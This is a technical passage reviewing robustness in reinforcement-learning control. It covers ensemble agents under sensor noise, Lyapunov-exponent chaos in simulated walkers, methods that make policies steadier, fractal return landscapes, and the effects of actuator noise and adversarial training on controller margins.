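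Combining agents mattered more when conditions differed from those in training. All the agents trained without noise and with the correct physical parameters. Botteghi and colleagues then added noise to the sensor readings, gave the agents wrong parameter values, or did both, running 20 episodes for each seed at error levels of up to 40 percent. HypEMBER and HypeRL performed best at low error levels. Above about 10 percent, HypEMBER and SUNRISE, the two methods with several actors, generally performed best, and HypEMBER usually scored higher. Choosing actions by the penalized score helped when the sensors were noisy, but it did no better than averaging when the parameters in the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation were wrong.

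They also report one example from each task in detail. The Kuramoto-Sivashinsky example had 20 percent sensor noise and 30 percent parameter error. In the particle example, both were 40 percent.

| Example and condition | HypEMBER | SUNRISE | HypeRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuramoto-Sivashinsky, no errors | −53.6 | −59.4 | −52.6 |
| Noisy sensors | −67.1 | −70.8 | −68.1 |
| Wrong parameter | −61.1 | −73.7 | −66.7 |
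| Both | −76.7 | −84.7 | −89.1 |
| Particle, no errors | −9.8 | −8.8 | −44.7 |
| Noisy sensors | −315.9 | −629.8 | −376.6 |
| Wrong parameters | −9.1 | −8.3 | −155.2 |
| Both | −307.8 | −631.4 | −368.1 |

HypEMBER has the best score in every row with sensor noise. SUNRISE does slightly better than HypEMBER on the particle task when the sensors are accurate, and on the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation it loses fewer points when noise is added (11.4 against 13.5). Each row compares only one starting state, so small differences mean little. In the particle example, HypEMBER and HypeRL scored a little better with both kinds of error than with sensor noise alone, which is probably chance.

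### When agreement hides a shared fault

Training runs can agree and still all produce agents with the same fault. Suppose a training method has a 10 percent chance of producing an agent that fails in a particular situation, and a company trains ten agents for ten robots. If the faults are independent, one robot will have the fault on average, and the chance that all ten have it is one in ten billion. If training makes all the agents identical, the average is still one, but there is a 10 percent chance that all ten robots will fail in that situation.

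If training runs produce identical agents, testing a second one gives no new information, and replacing a faulty agent with another from the same method doesn't help. Using a known controller as a prior can introduce a shared fault, because every run inherits the controller's mistakes.

Even agents that train separately can make correlated errors if they use the same simulator, reward or range of starting states, and averaging can't remove the errors they have in common. Lindenberg and colleagues saw a similar risk when agents learn from each other's estimates, and suggested keeping separate records of experience and updating the shared estimates less often.

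Disagreement can also serve as a warning. HypEMBER's critics disagreed more when the sensors were noisy and, in the particle task, in the fastest parts of the flow, where a wrong action has the largest effect. An operator could respond to high disagreement by slowing the machine down or switching to a simpler controller. Training agents to agree even in states they have rarely seen may weaken this warning where it would be most useful.

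Agreement between training runs is most useful while engineers are developing a controller. If they change the reward and the robot's gait changes, they need to know whether the new reward or just a new seed caused the difference. Hussing and colleagues cite this as one of the main reasons to want consistent runs, but leave open when it would be better to preserve different solutions to the same task.

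## Simulated walkers whose paths diverge after a tiny disturbance

Even in a deterministic simulator, a policy can behave very differently when started from two almost identical states. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a SAC policy to make a simulated two-legged robot walk, then removed the randomness from its actions. They ran it from starting states that differed only in torso angle, by 0.0005 degrees. The rewards were practically the same for about 50 steps, then diverged, and the returns ended up far apart.

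The Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation is chaotic without control, and a trained agent suppressed the chaos. The walker is chaotic only when a trained policy controls it.

### How fast two paths separate

The largest Lyapunov exponent measures the separation:

λ₁ = lim (1/t) ln(|sₜ − ŝₜ| / |s₀ − ŝ₀|)

Here s and ŝ are the states in two rollouts. The limit takes their starting difference to zero and the time t to infinity. A small difference changes roughly in proportion to e^(λ₁t), so it grows if λ₁ is positive and shrinks if λ₁ is negative.

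A system with N state variables has N exponents, because a difference can grow in one direction and shrink in another. The system stretches and squeezes a tiny ball of starting states into an ellipsoid, and each exponent gives the average growth rate along one axis. The sum of the exponents gives the growth rate of the volume. With exponents of 0.1 and −0.3, ten steps stretch one axis by a factor of 2.7 and shrink the other to 5 percent of its length. The area falls to 14 percent of its original value, even though states along the long axis have moved apart.

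Young and Pugeault classify systems by the signs of these two quantities:

| Largest exponent | Sum of exponents | Class | Nearby paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Negative | Stable | Converge |
| Positive | Negative | Chaotic | Separate but stay in a bounded region |
| Positive | Positive | Unstable | Separate, and the volume between them grows |

The signs of the Lyapunov exponents alone do not prove that a system is chaotic. The motion must also stay bounded, as a walker's joint angles and speeds do. A linear system with exponents of 0.1 and −0.3 has a negative sum, but almost all its trajectories diverge to infinity. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, also point out that an unstable resting point can give a positive exponent without chaos.

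Young and Pugeault estimated all the exponents with a standard numerical method:

1. Draw a starting state and make one copy of it for each state variable (18 for the walker). Displace each copy by 0.0001 in a different direction.
2. Run the original and the copies for ten steps under the same policy.
3. Measure the displacement of the first copy from the original. For the second copy, subtract the part of its displacement that points the same way as the first, then measure what remains. Continue in this way through all the copies.
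4. Record the logarithm of each displacement's growth. Reset every displacement to a length of 0.0001 in its new direction.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a hundred times, for 1,000 steps in total, and divide each sum of logarithms by 1,000.

If the first displacement grows from 0.0001 to 0.0005 in ten steps, that round contributes ln(5)/10, or about 0.16 per step. Resetting the length keeps the difference small enough to continue growing exponentially. Without the subtraction in step 3, all the copies would turn toward the direction of fastest growth, and the method would yield only the largest exponent.

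### Seven tasks with and without a trained policy

The seven tasks were moving a point mass to a target, balancing a pole on a cart, swinging the pole up, making the walker stand, walk and run, and making a cheetah run. For each task, Young and Pugeault trained three policies each with SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3, which learns a model of the system and trains its policy on trajectories that the model generates. They averaged the exponents of each of the 63 policies over 20 starting states. For comparison, they also tested a controller that never acts.

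Without any action, the largest exponent was zero on every task. A cart that isn't pushed stays where it is, so a small difference in its starting position neither grows nor shrinks. SAC and TD3 made the exponent negative on the point-mass and cart-pole tasks, whose rewards favor holding the system in one place. Dreamer V3's exponents on these tasks were slightly positive. Its cart-pole kept circling within a region of high reward instead of settling.

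On the walker and cheetah tasks, all three algorithms produced a positive largest exponent and a negative sum of exponents. These signs are the same in all 12 combinations of task and algorithm, so they are unlikely to depend on a few unlucky seeds. The sizes of the exponents are less certain because each comes from only three training runs.

The comparison with an inactive controller can't show whether a walker can walk without chaos, because a walker without a controller falls down and lies still instead of walking.

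For Dreamer V3's walking policies, the average exponent was 0.1614 per step. At this rate, an error of 0.0001 reaches a size of 1 after

ln(1/0.0001)/0.1614 = 9.21/0.1614 ≈ 57 steps

A distance of 1 only roughly marks the point at which the error is as large as the movements, because it mixes meters, radians and speeds. Better sensors would not help much, because the error grows exponentially. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely would extend the 57 steps to about 100, and an episode lasts 1,000.

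Errors grow much more slowly per action in the uncontrolled Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation. Its Lyapunov exponent is about 0.04 per time unit, and Zeng and Graham's agent acted four times per time unit, so an error grows by about 1% per action.

### Different paths with the same return

A walker with a positive Lyapunov exponent can keep walking without falling, even though nobody can predict its exact posture far ahead. Suppose the reward varies between 0.9 and 1.0 once per stride, averaging 0.95, and each stride takes 20 time steps. If a small disturbance eventually puts one walker half a stride behind another, their postures will be very different at any given moment. Their rewards can differ by 0.1 on a single time step, but both walkers still earn a total of 950 over 50 full strides.

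The natural target for a walking robot is a largest Lyapunov exponent of about zero, because even a perfectly regular gait does not have a negative one. A push that moves the walker slightly ahead in its stride leaves it ahead, just as a displaced cart stays displaced if nothing pushes it back.

People also walk with irregular gaits. *Does variability of footfall kinematics correlate with dynamic stability* describes human walking as chaotic and treats slower divergence as a sign of greater stability. *Quantifying Dynamic Balance in Young, Elderly and Parkinson's Individuals* reports that researchers often calculate the exponent both over the first stride and over the fourth to tenth. These exponents come from recordings of people, whose muscles and surroundings add noise, so they are not comparable with exponents from a deterministic simulator. They do show that a walker's paths can diverge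 without the walker falling.

Young and Pugeault also calculated a Lyapunov exponent for the sequence of rewards. On the point-mass and cart-pole tasks, this exponent was negative for all three algorithms, meaning that rewards converged even though Dreamer V3's states diverged. On the walker and cheetah tasks, the rewards diverged as well.

Diverging rewards can still add up to the same return, as they did for the two walkers. The exponent measures how fast a small difference grows, not how large it eventually becomes. Stronger evidence of harm comes from a test in which Young and Pugeault pushed a walker controlled by one SAC policy in a single direction with varying force. The policy did well on average, but some pushes greatly reduced the return. Similar forces could also give very different results. The test covered only one policy and one direction, so it is unclear how common such losses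 are.

A difference in posture most obviously changes the return when it leads to a fall, because a robot on the ground earns little for the rest of the episode. *GIFT* (Young and Pugeault, 2026) shows a simulated humanoid that falls under an ordinary SAC policy but stays upright from the same starting position under a version of the policy with less chaotic motion.

The same experiments show that a low exponent doesn't guarantee good control. On the humanoid walking task, SAC policies had an exponent of 0.19 and an average return of 920 out of 1,000. PPO policies had a much lower exponent, 0.012, but a return of only 28. They had barely learned the task, and the motion of a collapsed robot can easily be predictable.

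A robot that works near people has to stay upright and move predictably, but one that crosses an empty field may only need to stay upright. *Reinforcement learning at the edge of chaos* (Young, 2026) treats predictability as a separate goal that a designer can trade off against task performance.

### Training policies to keep nearby paths together

To make the motion less chaotic, Young and Pugeault added a penalty to Dreamer V3. The learned model is partly random, so it can produce several different futures from one starting state. During training, it generates three such futures, and the penalty is

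Σₜ [Var(Sₜ) + Var(Hₜ)]

Sₜ is the set of three predicted states at step t, and Hₜ is the set of three internal memory states of the model. If the model's small random differences grow quickly, the futures spread out and the penalty is large. A policy can lower the penalty by pulling nearby paths together, but also by keeping to movements that the model predicts with more certainty. The table gives averages over three training runs:

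| Task | Largest exponent, ordinary | Largest exponent, with penalty | Return, ordinary | Return, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 0.0326 | −0.0275 | 869.5 | 880.5 |
| Cart-pole balance | 0.0249 | 0.0231 | 978.6 | 970.5 |
| Cart-pole swing-up | 0.0149 | 0.0235 | 781.4 | 866.4 |
| Walker stand | 0.1688 | 0.0654 | 973.0 | 961.6 |
| Walker walk | 0.1614 | 0.1405 | 948.6 | 950.7 |
| Walker run | 0.1345 | 0.1106 | 646.3 | 698.4 |
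| Cheetah run | 0.0337 | 0.0283 | 737.7 | 675.2 |

The exponent fell on six of the seven tasks, but only the point mass became stable. For the standing walker, an error of 0.0001 now takes about 141 steps to grow to 1, compared with 55 before. For the walking walker, the time increased only from 57 to 66 steps.

On cart-pole swing-up, the exponent rose by more than half. One possible reason is that the model looks only 15 steps ahead. With an exponent of 0.0149 per step, the variance between two paths grows by a factor of just 1.6 in that time, compared with about 127 for an exponent of 0.1614, so slow divergence adds little to the penalty. But the point mass also had a low exponent and improved greatly, so this can't be the whole explanation. The rise could also be due to chance, since the table doesn't show how much the three runs differed.

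Young and Pugeault then added random errors to the policies' observations, although none of the policies had trained with such errors. The penalty improved returns on four of the six tasks. Surprisingly, these included cart-pole swing-up, where the exponent had risen, but not the standing walker, where it had fallen by 61 percent. The lower exponent did make the standing walker's posture more predictable, as its paths stayed closer together in the example Young and Pugeault plotted.

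Their 2026 method, GIFT, works with any algorithm and does not need a learned model. It starts from the observation that a reward often constrains only part of the state. The humanoid walking reward, for example, depends on the torso's height, angle and speed, so the policy has little reason to correct a small error in an arm's position. GIFT continues the training of a finished policy with a reward that covers everything the policy observes:

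1. Run the policy for 1,000 steps from each of 128 starting states, and save the sequence of observations from the rollout with the highest return.
2. At each step of further training, find the saved observation closest to the current one and take its successor as the target.
3. Reward the policy for reaching an observation close to the target.

The reward is 1/((κd)² + 1), where d is the distance to the target and κ² is 17/3. It equals 1 at the target, 0.5 at a distance of 0.42 and 0.15 at a distance of 1. The original reward is no longer used. The target depends on the nearest saved observation, not on elapsed time, so a walker slightly ahead in its stride is not penalized.

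Young and Pugeault trained three agents per combination and measured the exponents from 100 starting states:

| Task | SAC | SAC with GIFT | PPO | PPO with GIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker stand | 0.0433 | 0.0036 | 0.0084 | 0.0065 |
| Walker walk | 0.0661 | 0.0047 | 0.0455 | 0.0526 |
| Walker run | 0.0841 | 0.0106 | 0.1068 | 0.0635 |
| Humanoid stand | 0.0654 | 0.0057 | 0.0116 | 0.0036 |
| Humanoid walk | 0.1918 | 0.0034 | 0.0117 | 0.0048 |
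| Humanoid run | 0.2058 | 0.0040 | 0.0096 | 0.0064 |

They report roughly a tenfold reduction for both algorithms, but the figures support this only for SAC. For PPO, the exponent fell by at most a factor of about 3, and on the walking task it rose slightly.

The SAC results show that walking in this simulator does not require strong chaos, which was unclear from the inactive controller. With GIFT, the walking policies' return went from 976 to 974, while their exponent fell to about a fourteenth of its original value. On the humanoid walking task, an error of 0.0001 would grow to 1 in about 48 steps under the original policy, but only to about 0.003 after 1,000 steps with GIFT.

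These returns and exponents are interquartile means, so they may not reflect occasional falls. Young and Pugeault also warn that GIFT may work poorly if the robot starts far from the saved path or can't observe everything that affects its motion. (Other methods train a Lyapunov function, which can certify that a controller brings the system back to its target.)

### Tiny changes to the weights

Training changes a policy's weights thousands of times, and each change sends the robot along a slightly different path. If the motion is chaotic, even a very small update can change the return. The return landscape maps each possible set of weights to its return.

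A rough calculation shows how chaos affects its shape. Suppose that a change of size δ to the weights separates two paths at a rate of λ per step. The paths stay close for about T = ln(1/δ)/λ steps. From then on, their rewards can be completely different, but discounting has reduced the weight of those rewards to

γᵀ = δ^(−ln γ/λ)

Wang and colleagues prove a precise version of this result for deterministic policies. If λ is larger than −ln γ, the discounted return J satisfies

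|J(θ) − J(θ′)| ≤ C‖θ − θ′‖^p, with p = −ln γ/λ

for weights θ′ close to θ, where C is a constant. This property is called Hölder continuity. When λ is smaller than −ln γ, p is 1, and halving the change to the weights halves the largest possible change in the return.

For γ = 0.99, −ln γ is 0.01005. With the exponent of 0.1614 from Dreamer V3's walking policies, p is 0.01005/0.1614, or 0.062. Halving the change to the weights then lowers the bound by only 4 percent, and halving the bound requires a change about 68,000 times smaller. A curve with such a low p can be a fractal, as jagged under magnification as from a distance. In that case it has no slope for algorithms such as PPO to estimate when deciding how to change the weights.

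Fine-tuning with GIFT brought five of SAC's six exponents below the criterion's threshold of 0.01005, which all six had originally exceeded.

The theorem limits how rough the landscape can be, but does not prove that a particular landscape is rough. Wang and colleagues give an example that is as rough as the bound allows. They also note that a constant reward makes the landscape flat, however chaotic the motion. Something similar should hold for a reward that barely depends on where the walker is in its stride.

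The theorem also assumes that the rollout never ends. Over a fixed number of steps, the landscape is smooth if the physics is smooth, but its slope could still be far too steep to use. At an exponential growth rate of 0.1614 per step, small differences can grow by a factor of about 10⁷⁰ over 1,000 steps.

Wang and colleagues tested the idea on randomly initialized networks. They changed the weights in very small increments along one direction and calculated the discounted return after each change. On Hopper, the one-legged robot, the curve was almost straight at γ = 0.8, uneven at 0.9 and showed no usable slope at 0.99. The theorem predicts this order because a lower γ gives less weight to the steps after the paths separate. But a lower γ also makes training short-sighted, since at γ = 0.8 a reward 20 steps away counts for about 1 percent of an immediate one.

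They also developed a way to estimate the roughness from samples, by adding random changes with standard deviation σ to the weights and measuring the variance of the return. On a smooth landscape, doubling σ quadruples the variance, so a plot of the two on logarithmic scales has a slope of 2. An inverted pendulum, which is not chaotic, gave a slope of 1.98. For the acrobot, the estimated p was 0.43, which corresponds to a slope of 0.86.

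Many simulators stop the episode when the robot falls, which can make the landscape rough even without chaos. *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2022) notes that stopping this way adds sudden jumps. If one set of weights barely keeps the robot upright and a neighboring set lets it fall, the return can drop sharply even if the motion is otherwise regular.

Training often succeeds anyway, partly because most algorithms choose actions partly at random while they learn. This averages the return over many paths and smooths out the fine detail of the landscape. *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) analyzes the tradeoff. More randomness makes the landscape smoother, but moves it further from the landscape for a policy that runs without randomness.

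### What one more update can do

Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, measured how much a single update changes the return of a trained policy. They trained 20 agents with each of TD3, SAC and PPO and saved every agent at ten points in training, for a total of 600 policies. They then made 1,000 copies of each policy, updated each copy once on a different random batch of experience, and ran it once for 1,000 steps. The physics, actions and starting state had no randomness, so any spread in the returns came from the updates.

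Policies with similar average returns differed widely in how much their returns varied after one more training update. For some, almost every update gave about the same return, while for others, up to roughly 10 percent of updates cut it to less than half of its most common value. On Hopper, one policy with widely varying returns used a curved gait that was sometimes faster but prone to failure, while a steadier policy with a similar return hopped upright.

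Rahn and colleagues then compared successful and failed rollouts from updates to the same policy. The failed rollouts typically showed a sudden misstep after almost identical rewards, rather than slightly lower rewards throughout. The two-legged robot fell, which ended its episode, while Half-Cheetah got stuck and earned little, though it sometimes recovered. The walker's rewards were also nearly identical for 50 steps. Amplification of small differences would explain both patterns, but Rahn and colleagues did not measure Lyapunov exponents.

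A deterministic policy gets the same return every time it starts from the same state in a deterministic simulator. Repeating the test therefore doesn't show how close the policy is to failure, but testing it after small changes to its weights does. In a smaller test with TD3, Rahn and colleagues also found failures after updates when they started the robots from other states the agents had visited.

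Rahn and colleagues trained new networks to imitate TD3 policies, and the imitators were about as likely to fail after an update as the originals, so the sensitivity does not come only from learning by trial and error. The training method still seems to matter. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) measured how far random changes can move a policy's weights before it can no longer perform its task. The typical distance was 2.2 to 5.7 times as large for evolution strategies as for PPO, depending on how the paper defined that point. Evolution strategies test randomly altered weights during training, which should favor policies that tolerate such changes.

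Rahn and colleagues also mixed the weights of two policies in varying proportions. When both came from the same training run, the mixtures almost always kept a good return, even if the policies were hundreds of thousands of updates apart. Mixtures of policies from different runs often performed very badly. Averaging weights is therefore not a reliable way to combine separately trained agents, even where averaging their actions works.

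Because good paths exist between steady and unsteady policies from the same run, it should be possible to make an unsteady policy steadier without first making it worse. Rahn and colleagues did this by filtering the updates of TD3:

1. Estimate the average of the worst returns that follow further updates to the current policy.
2. Propose a new update and make the same estimate for the updated policy.
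3. Accept the update if the second estimate is not much lower than the first. Otherwise restore the old networks.

After only 40 updates, this method had reduced the probability of a large drop in return more than ordinary TD3 had. But it needs many extra rollouts to judge each proposed update, which is feasible in a fast simulator but would take far too long on a physical robot or in a detailed fluid simulation.

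### Finding steadier policies from the distribution of returns

Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, avoid these extra rollouts by replacing PPO's ordinary critic with one that estimates the whole distribution of returns. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) proposes that such critics can prevent some of the failures that chaos causes when a critic learns only the average return.

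PPO makes an action more or less likely according to its advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than the critic expected. Jabs and colleagues subtract a penalty from the advantage:

A − w × kurtosis

The weight w sets the strength of the penalty. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the fourth power of the standard deviation. It is 3 for a Gaussian distribution and higher when extreme results are more common. If a state leads to a return of 1,000 with 90 percent probability and 0 otherwise, the kurtosis of its returns is 8.1. If both outcomes are equally likely, it is 1, although the spread is wider and failure is five times as common. The penalty therefore discourages rare extremes rather than spread in general, and the rest of the advantage has to discourage frequent failures.

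Another version of the method subtracts skewness, a measure of asymmetry, from the advantage. Skewness is negative when the long tail consists of low returns, and it is −2.7 in the example with 10 percent failures. Subtracting a negative number raises the advantage, so the formula as Jabs and colleagues print it would favor the low-return tails that the method should prevent, unless their program uses the absolute value.

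They trained ten agents with each method on each of four tasks. The table gives the standard deviation of the returns after an update, averaged over the ten agents. The last column gives the correlation between the critic's estimates and the returns after updates to the PPO policies.

| Task | PPO | PPO with rejected updates | Distributional critic | With kurtosis penalty | With skewness penalty | Critic-return correlation |
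|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 105.5 | 89.1 | 94.0 | 77.1 | 98.2 | 0.49 |
| Half-Cheetah | 264.6 | 369.7 | 312.8 | 413.2 | 287.6 | 0.74 |
| Hopper | 234.3 | 207.1 | 233.9 | 57.8 | 142.3 | 0.50 |
| Walker2D | 799.4 | 643.3 | 1,246.2 | 196.1 | 226.8 | 0.20 |

The kurtosis penalty reduced the spread by about 75 percent on Hopper and on Walker2D, a two-legged robot, with returns comparable to PPO's. The distributional critic alone made Walker2D much less steady, so the improvement there came from the penalty. On Half-Cheetah, the penalty increased the spread by 56 percent, and rejecting updates also increased it.

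Jabs and colleagues suggest that the penalty helps when the critic tracks the returns poorly and does harm when it already tracks them well. Half-Cheetah, which has the highest correlation between critic and returns, fits this explanation. But Ant and Hopper have almost the same correlation, and the penalty reduced the spread by 27 percent on one and 75 percent on the other. With only four tasks, and no figures for how much the ten agents differed, the correlation does not yet reliably predict when the penalty will help. For now, an engineer would have to train policies with and without the penalty and measure the spread after an update for each.

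## Noise and error in the actuators

Actuation noise disturbs a system at every step, unlike an error in the starting state, so its effect depends on how much of each error the controller corrects before the next one arrives.

### One linear system with noise

Let x be a system's deviation from its target. At each step the policy commands a correction of −kx, and the actuator adds a random error w:

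x′ = x − kx + w = ρx + w

Here x′ is the deviation one step later, and ρ = 1 − k is the share of a deviation that remains after one correction. *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator* (2026) gives the general form for several state variables, s′ = Fs + Bε, with a matrix F in place of ρ.

Suppose the errors are independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. Each new error has nothing to do with the present deviation, so the variances add. If v is the variance of x, the variance one step later is ρ²v + σ². In the long run the variance stops changing, which means that v = ρ²v + σ², and therefore

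v = σ²/(1 − ρ²)

With σ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the variance is 0.01/0.75, or 0.0133, and the standard deviation is 0.12, only slightly more than that of the noise itself. With ρ = 0.99, the variance is 0.01/0.0199, or 0.50, and the standard deviation is 0.71, about six times as large for the same actuator. If the noise is Gaussian and the safe range ends at a deviation of 0.5, the system with ρ = 0.5 is outside that range in about 15 steps per million, and the system with ρ = 0.99 is outside it in about half of all steps.

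The same ρ determines how long a bad starting state matters. An initial deviation x₀ shrinks to ρⁿx₀ after n steps, so it takes 7 steps to fall below 1 percent of its original size when ρ is 0.5, and 459 steps when ρ is 0.99. The system's Lyapunov exponent is ln ρ, which is −0.69 per step in the first case and −0.01 in the second. How quickly a policy recovers from a displaced start therefore gives some indication of how well it will tolerate noise. This fits the results on the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation, where the agent that brought every trajectory close to one steady state was hardly affected by noisy jets. The formula doesn't apply to the simulated walkers, because their nearby paths separate.

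### Errors that grow with the command

This noise is additive, meaning that its size does not depend on the command. In the LQR problem, where the controller knows the whole state, additive noise leaves the optimal gain unchanged, as *Analyzing the Variance of Policy Gradient Estimators for the Linear-Quadratic Regulator* (2019) notes. Adding it during training should therefore not change the policy that a successful learner reaches.

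Most tasks are not linear-quadratic, and additive noise can matter in those tasks. A cart with a noisy motor should keep farther from the end of its track than a cart with a precise one, because running off the track ends the episode.

An error in the actuator's gain changes the best policy even in the linear case. Suppose the actuator delivers (1 + δ)u when the policy commands u, where δ is random with a mean of zero and a variance of s². A stronger correction now brings a larger error with it. If the system is x′ = ax + (1 + δ)u and the cost counts only the deviation, the expected squared deviation after one step is

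(ax + u)² + s²u²

The best command is u = −ax/(1 + s²), which is weaker than the command −ax that would be best without the error.

With a = 2 and s = 0.55, the policy designed for a perfect actuator commands −2x, and the average squared deviation grows by 21 percent per step. The policy that allows for the error commands −1.54x, and the average squared deviation shrinks by 7 percent per step. *Learning robust control for LQR systems with multiplicative noise via policy gradient* (2019) similarly warns that a policy that is optimal without noise can destabilize a system with even a small amount of this multiplicative noise. In the formula for the optimal policy in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Entropy Regularized Linear-Quadratic Control* (2025), noise in the gain acts like an additional penalty on effort.

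So adding random forces during training isn't enough to prepare a policy for a motor that is weaker or stronger than specified.

### An optimal controller with almost no margin

The problem can be much worse when the controller has to estimate part of the state. Venkataraman and Seiler (2018) studied this in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, using an example that John Doyle published in 1978. The system is unstable and has two state variables. Even without interaction between the variables, deviations grow by about 10.5 percent per 0.1-second step. One noisy sensor measures only the first variable.

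The optimal controller for this problem multiplies an estimate of the state by the LQR gain. The estimate comes from a Kalman filter, which updates it at every step:

x̂ₜ₊₁ = Ax̂ₜ + Buₜ + L(yₜ − Cx̂ₜ)

Here x̂ is the estimate, and L weights the difference between the sensor reading y and the expected reading Cx̂. The term Bu is accurate only if the actuator delivers exactly what the controller commanded. If the actuator delivers a little more, the forecast is wrong at every step, and the controller bases its next command on that forecast.

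Such a loop may tolerate very little actuator error. The one in Doyle's example stays stable only while the actuator delivers between 98.02 and 100.07 percent of its nominal strength. LQR with exact measurements of the whole state, by contrast, is proven to have a good stability margin.

Venkataraman and Seiler then tried to learn a controller for the same system without giving the learner the model. Their policy had two internal memory variables and four adjustable parameters. They drew 30,000 random sets of parameters, improved each with 100 gradient steps and kept the best.

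| Controller | Cost | Actuator strengths that keep the loop stable |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 137,300 | 98.02% to 100.07% |
| Learned | 148,800 | 96.33% to 101.09% |

The learned controller does about 8 percent worse than the optimal one on the training objective and is nearly as fragile. Venkataraman and Seiler calculated the expected reward and its gradient exactly instead of estimating them from rollouts, which made the problem much easier than ordinary reinforcement learning. The fragility therefore comes from the reward, which doesn't depend on how the loop would behave with a slightly different actuator, and not from too little data or a badly trained critic. A better learner would get closer to the optimum, and its controller could have even less margin.

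Their other example was a simplified flexible aircraft, with a slow motion of the whole body and a faster, lightly damped vibration. They repeated the search 25 times. The cost of the resulting controllers ranged only from 0.0075 to 0.0085, but their disk margins ranged from 1.0131 to 1.31. A disk margin of m means that the loop stays stable for any actuator gain between 1/m and m times the nominal one, and for certain delays. One controller could become unstable with an actuator about 1.3 percent too strong, while another could tolerate an excess of 31 percent. Comparing the controllers by cost alone would have missed this difference, but testing each one with a slightly weaker and a slightly stronger actuator would have exposed it.

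### Changing the actuator's strength during training

More noise during training can make a controller less tolerant of actuator error. In Doyle's example, the margin shrinks as the random disturbance to the state grows, probably because the Kalman filter relies more on the sensor when the system is noisier. The controller then reacts more strongly to every reading, which is dangerous if the actuator exaggerates the reaction further.

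Venkataraman and Seiler instead multiplied the command by 1 + δ during training. They drew δ at random from the range −b to b each time they collected data, so the policy had to do well on average over actuators of different strengths. If a policy is unstable with some of those actuators, its cost with them grows without limit as the run gets longer, so its average cost over a long run is high.

The experiments covered values of b from 0 to 0.4, with 20 searches per value for Doyle's example and 25 for the aircraft. In both cases the average margin increased with b, and so did the cost under normal conditions. The engineer can therefore use b to choose how much performance to give up for a larger margin. Changing the reward can also help, but less directly, and in Doyle's example penalizing deviations more heavily makes the controller even more fragile.

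These are small linear systems, but the approach extends to robots. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) trains policies with gain errors that stay fixed for a whole episode, to imitate worn or mismatched motors. The method does not cover action delays or motors that reach their limits.

### Training against an adversary

Random changes during training may miss the most damaging errors. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) therefore trained a second network, the adversary, to choose harmful actions, and limited its influence in one of two ways.

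In the replacement version, the adversary takes over completely with probability α:

π_mix(a|s) = (1 − α)π(a|s) + απ̄(a|s)

Here π is the policy and π̄ the adversary. In the blending version, the system always receives a mixture of the policy's action b and the adversary's action b̄:

a = (1 − α)b + αb̄

Suppose the policy commands 0.5, the adversary commands −1 and α is 0.1. Replacement sends the system 0.5 in 90 percent of steps and −1 in the rest, while blending sends it 0.35 at every step. Tessler and colleagues compare replacement to a sudden push and blending to a constant opposing force, such as the extra weight of a robot that is heavier than expected.

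In both versions, the policy is chosen to maximize the return and the adversary to minimize it. Some deterministic policy is always optimal with replacement, but with blending the best policy may have to choose its actions at random. In one of the paper's examples, actions range from −1 to 1 and the reward is the square of the action. If α is 0.1 and the policy always chooses 1, the adversary chooses −1, which makes the blended action 0.8 and the reward 0.64. If the policy instead chooses 1 or −1 with equal probability, the adversary can't reliably oppose it, and the expected reward is at least 0.9², or 0.81.

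The training loop extends DDPG:

1. In each state, compute the actions of the actor and the adversary, combine them by one of the two formulas and apply the result.
2. Update the critic and the actor as in DDPG, with the critic estimating the return of the combined behavior.
3. After N updates of the actor, adjust the adversary once toward actions that the critic rates lower.

Tessler and colleagues chose the settings by testing combinations on Hopper, with five seeds for each. They settled on α = 0.1 for both versions, with N = 10 for replacement and N = 1 for blending, and then used the same settings on other simulated robots.

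*Taming the Adversary* (2026) describes how an adversary that learns faster than the policy can produce overly aggressive disturbances and make training unstable. Limiting the adversary to altering the policy's actions bounds its influence, but this suits errors in the actions better than lasting changes to the system. When Tessler and colleagues gave the adversary more updates than the policy, performance fell. Their theory for the replacement version predicts the same result either way, but it assumes exact calculations, which the neural networks only approximate.

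When the trained policies were tested on robots with a different mass and with random actions replacing some of the policy's own, both versions did better than ordinary DDPG on most tasks. The replacement version did worse on an inverted pendulum, possibly because even occasional adversarial pushes are too much for a pole that the policy has to keep balanced, or because the settings chosen for Hopper did not suit this task.

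Both versions also beat DDPG on most tasks when nothing disturbed the robot. To find out why, Tessler and colleagues let the actor collect its data without interference and used the adversary only when updating the networks. Most of the improvement remained with blending, but with replacement it depended on the adversary acting during data collection. These interventions seem to have helped the agent explore, since on Hopper replacement outperformed DDPG even without exploration noise. Some of the benefit may therefore have little to do with tolerance of faulty actuators. DDPG is also easy to improve on, because its training can fail for reasons unrelated to actuation noise.

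### Random and worst-case errors

The linear system shows why an adversary can do much more harm than random noise. The table compares three kinds of error that never exceed 0.1. It gives the long-run standard deviation of x for random errors, and the deviation at which x settles, 0.1/(1 − ρ), for the constant error.

| Error at each step | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Random, anywhere from −0.1 to 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.41 |
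| Random, either −0.1 or 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.71 |
| Always 0.1 | 0.20 | 10 |

Random errors partly cancel each other, while errors in one direction accumulate until the controller's corrections balance them. The difference between their effects is much larger when the controller corrects slowly. A small constant fault in a motor can therefore be worse than large random noise.

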